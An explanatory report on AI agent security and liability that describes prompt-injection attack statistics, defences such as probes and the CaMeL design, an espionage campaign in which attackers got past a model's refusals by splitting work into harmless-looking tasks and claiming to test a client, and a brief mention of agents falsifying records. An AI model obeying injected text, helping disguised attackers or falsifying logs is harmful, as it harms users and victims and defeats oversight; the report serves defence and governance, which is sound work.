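| Items read | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

q depends on the share of items that contain an attack and how often an attack works. If one item in 100 contains an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, q is 0.1 per cent. Most web pages and emails contain no attack, so q is probably much lower for an ordinary agent. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If it works on 0.1 per cent of their agents, sending it to 1,000 people will hijack one agent on average.

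An injected instruction can also keep affecting an agent after the agent leaves the page it came from. The instruction stays in the context for later steps, and if the agent copies it into its notes, it can affect later runs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that research teams demonstrated four kinds of attack on agents, including poisoned memory, within ten days in July 2026.

### How often attacks succeed

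*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. All 13 models tested were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. The table gives figures from Anthropic's system card for the chance, in per cent, that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

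| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

These are known attacks, and Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. The latest version of this attacker succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 in programming tasks when the model had no safeguards against injection. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 38 of them. The 57 per cent is closer to a worst case than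 to the risk of opening an average web page, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the agent's exact set-up and repeated attempts may attract attention.

Repeated attempts to hijack an agent raise the risk more slowly than they would if each attempt were independent. In one test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt to hijack an agent operating a computer succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, VentureBeat reports. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed 98 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was only 78.6 per cent after 200. Nearly every attempt seems to fail in some situations, while a few attempts are enough in others.

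Direct attacks succeed much less often than those hidden in outside content. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI's model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but only 97.13 per cent of hidden ones, so about one hidden attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier model.

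Figures from different companies are hard to compare. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent and OpenAI for one, while Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. Results for models are also a poor guide to the safety of finished products, which depends on the harness and permissions as well as the model. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11 per cent withstood a single hostile document, far worse than the benchmark results.

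### Defences and their costs

One defence is to inspect what the agent reads. Anthropic uses probes that examine tool results for text resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on them. For agents that use a browser, its strongest setting adds the classifier from auto mode, which can block a dangerous action. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios breached despite safeguards |
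|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attacks. But they only reduced the number of breached scenarios from 38 to 36, so they would mostly delay a persistent attacker rather than keep one out.

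The browser result is encouraging, but the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other, as when a measure against misuse exposes users to injection. When a separate filter detects a possible hacking request, Anthropic's software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, though Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The filter didn't choose requests at random, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to Opus 4.8.

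Developers can also train models on examples of attacks, but a larger collection isn't always better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A collection of thousands of examples may contain the same attack many times.

The NCSC's objection to detection, training and labelling is that they all try to add a distinction that the model lacks. A different approach is to have ordinary software keep untrusted text away from decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL:

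1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material. It can extract a price or an address but can't call tools.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and applies rules before every tool call. For example, it can refuse to send private data to an address that came from a web page.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. Some of the additional failures were on tasks that require the agent to decide what to do next from what it reads, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from doing this. CaMeL also can't verify that an extracted value is true, so the agent could still take a false price from a hotel's page.

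Narrow permissions limit the damage from a prompt injection, but don't make one less likely. IT Brief UK reports that the NCSC advises organisations to assume hostile prompts will arrive, and to restrict which systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. A travel-booking agent that can pay only the railway and a list of approved hotels can't send money to a stranger, whatever it reads, but it also can't book a hotel that isn't on the list.

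Asking the user to confirm payments to new recipients would restore some of that flexibility. But people approve most requests, and a hijacked agent may describe the payment misleadingly. The harness should therefore show the user the recipient and amount from the tool call, not from the model's description.

### Misuse: an espionage campaign

In misuse, the attacker is the agent's own user, not someone turning the agent against its user through prompt injection. Anthropic documented a prominent case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

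Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign to choose targets and approve major moves, such as going from scouting a network to attacking it. To get past the model's training, the attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and claimed to be testing a client's defences.

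Some security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that Anthropic had published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its claims. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to verify its results.

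The percentage is also hard to interpret because it measures a share of the work, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the most important decisions. An agent can do nearly all the work by trying thousands of routine steps, even if skilled people could have carried out the same attack without it. The agent still reduces the human work needed, so the same group can pursue more targets.

Models now refuse many openly malicious requests, but not all. In tests without additional safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of malicious programming requests and helped with 98.4 per cent of legitimate or ambiguous ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. These tests mostly measure how a model responds when the purpose of a request is visible. The 2025 attackers hid their purpose, so developers also have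 to look for patterns across many requests.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

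In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was that the AI tool belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the theft suggests that a company creates a new target when it gives an AI tool access to valuable systems, but it is poor evidence that AI has made thieves more capable. The thieves had prepared for months and might have found another way in, so Segal's argument doesn't settle how much the tool mattered.

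An attacker who controls an employee's account can hijack an agent without prompt injection by giving it an order. A probe that looks for hidden instructions wouldn't detect this, because the order comes openly from an authorized account. Limiting what the agent can access and requiring a second person to approve large transfers can work against both attacks.

### Who decided?

Suppose an employee's AI travel agent reads a planted sentence on page 40 of its search and pays 210 euros to a criminal at step 300. The employee set the goal, and the employer allowed payments up to 400 euros. A travel firm built the agent from another company's model, an open-source harness and a third company's booking tool. Only the criminal intended this payment, and nobody reviewed the steps that led to it.

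Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists reasons why investigators may struggle to reconstruct such a run. The agent's memory may have influenced the run in ways that are hard to trace. The same input can produce different outputs, a supplier may have updated the model without notice, and the web page may have changed. If several agents were involved, one may have accepted another's error and passed it on.

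Inria recommends recording prompts, changes to memory, tool calls and their results, and the version of every component. Such a log can show that the false account number entered the context on page 40. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted. The log must be stored where the agent cannot alter it, since agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records.

Finding the step that went wrong doesn't settle who should bear the loss. To decide that, courts can ask who was using the agent, what that person or company had promised, and who failed to take reasonable care. They don't always need to identify a person who decided on each action.

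### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most duties to two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The travel example would probably divide up as follows:

| Party | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, with separate duties |
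| Authors of the open-source harness | None, because a harness without a model isn't an AI system |
| Supplier of the booking tool | Supplier of a component |
| Travel firm that sells the finished agent | Provider of the AI system |
| Employer | Deployer |
| Someone using the agent for a holiday | None |

Osmond and Jego argue that the separation between provider and deployer no longer holds for agents assembled in this way. They imagine a company that takes an openly available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The company has changed what the system can do, but Osmond and Jego find no clear framework in the Act for attributing liability.

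The company in this example would probably be both the provider of the new system and its deployer, because putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use. A harder case is an employer that buys a finished AI travel agent and later connects it to the company's bank account. Under the Act, someone who substantially modifies a system becomes its provider only if the system is high-risk, such as one used in recruitment. A travel agent normally would not be high-risk.

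A provider can foresee the kind of harm an agent may cause even though the agent works out its own steps, so Osmond and Jego's objection on that ground has limited force here. Any developer who gives an agent a payment card can predict that it may pay the wrong recipient, even if nobody could have predicted a payment of 210 euros at step 300.

The Act sets duties and penalties but generally doesn't decide who must compensate a victim. To seek compensation, the employer in the example would have to rely on its contract with the travel firm or on national law.

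### What data-protection authorities say

An agent that handles personal data in the EU also falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which places responsibility on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how the data is processed. According to Inria, Spain's data-protection authority applies this to agents and expects the controller to manage the new risks they create. A company therefore remains responsible even when it lets the agent choose the steps.

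Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a train wouldn't usually count, but rejecting a job applicant could. Inria warns that the required safeguards, including human oversight and a way to contest the decision, may be hard to ensure. Under European guidance, a person's involvement has to be meaningful, so a manager's approval of every rejection without reading it may not meet that standard.

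Osmond and Jego report a warning from Britain's ICO that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly or give it more personal data than it needs. They reply that the fault then lies with developers who set the permissions badly, not with an agent that has widened its own purpose. Their reply supports the ICO more than it refutes it, because organisations can act on the warning by restricting permissions. For instance, an AI agent that books travel needs to know when its user is free, but not what every meeting is about or who else is attending.

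### Rulings on automated commitments

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. According to the chatbot, Jake Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket to travel after a relative's death and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

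This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. An agent that makes a purchase also raises the question of whether its user has agreed to a contract.

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a case of that kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical failure, trading programs on a cryptocurrency platform made trades at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed them, arguing among other things that they rested on a mistake. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when writing the program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. It found no mistake that would justify cancelling the trades, and the platform was in breach of contract.

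That reasoning doesn't fit agents built on language models well, because their developers don't write rules that fix each price, and the same input can lead to different purchases. A court could look instead at what the user knew when starting the run, but the user may have known only the destination and the budget.

### Is existing law enough?

People who favour existing law can start with the principle that a business answers for the tools it uses. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) applies this principle to contracts. It treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

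Others draw on the law of agency, although an AI agent isn't a legal person. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares the user of an AI system to an employer, who can be liable for an employee's wrongs without being personally at fault. This would avoid having to find who decided on step 300 and would give companies a reason to restrict what their agents can do. The analogy is weaker for a private traveller, who has little control over how the agent works and can't train or supervise it as an employer would.

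Product liability law can make the companies that built the agent liable for damage it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When an agent is assembled from many parts, the maker of a defective component can also be liable, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

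But they cover only harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so neither the employer's 210 euros nor a holidaymaker's unwanted ticket would qualify. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, argue that agents need governance of their own, although existing privacy laws still apply. Their reasons include the lack of consistent human oversight and the difficulty of determining whom an agent is acting for. They found only one formal framework written for agentic AI, which Singapore published in January 2026. Their evidence comes from 21 peer-reviewed articles, nearly all conceptual or legal analyses, so it shows that many scholars expect problems but not that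 courts have been unable to resolve them.

Existing law protects people best when they are customers with a contract with the company that runs the agent, as in the Air Canada case. It protects them less well when an agent causes financial loss to someone who has no such contract, or when the company being sued holds the only record of what the agent did. Requiring companies to keep logs and disclose them to injured parties would help under any theory of liability, whether the law treats an agent more like an employee or a product.
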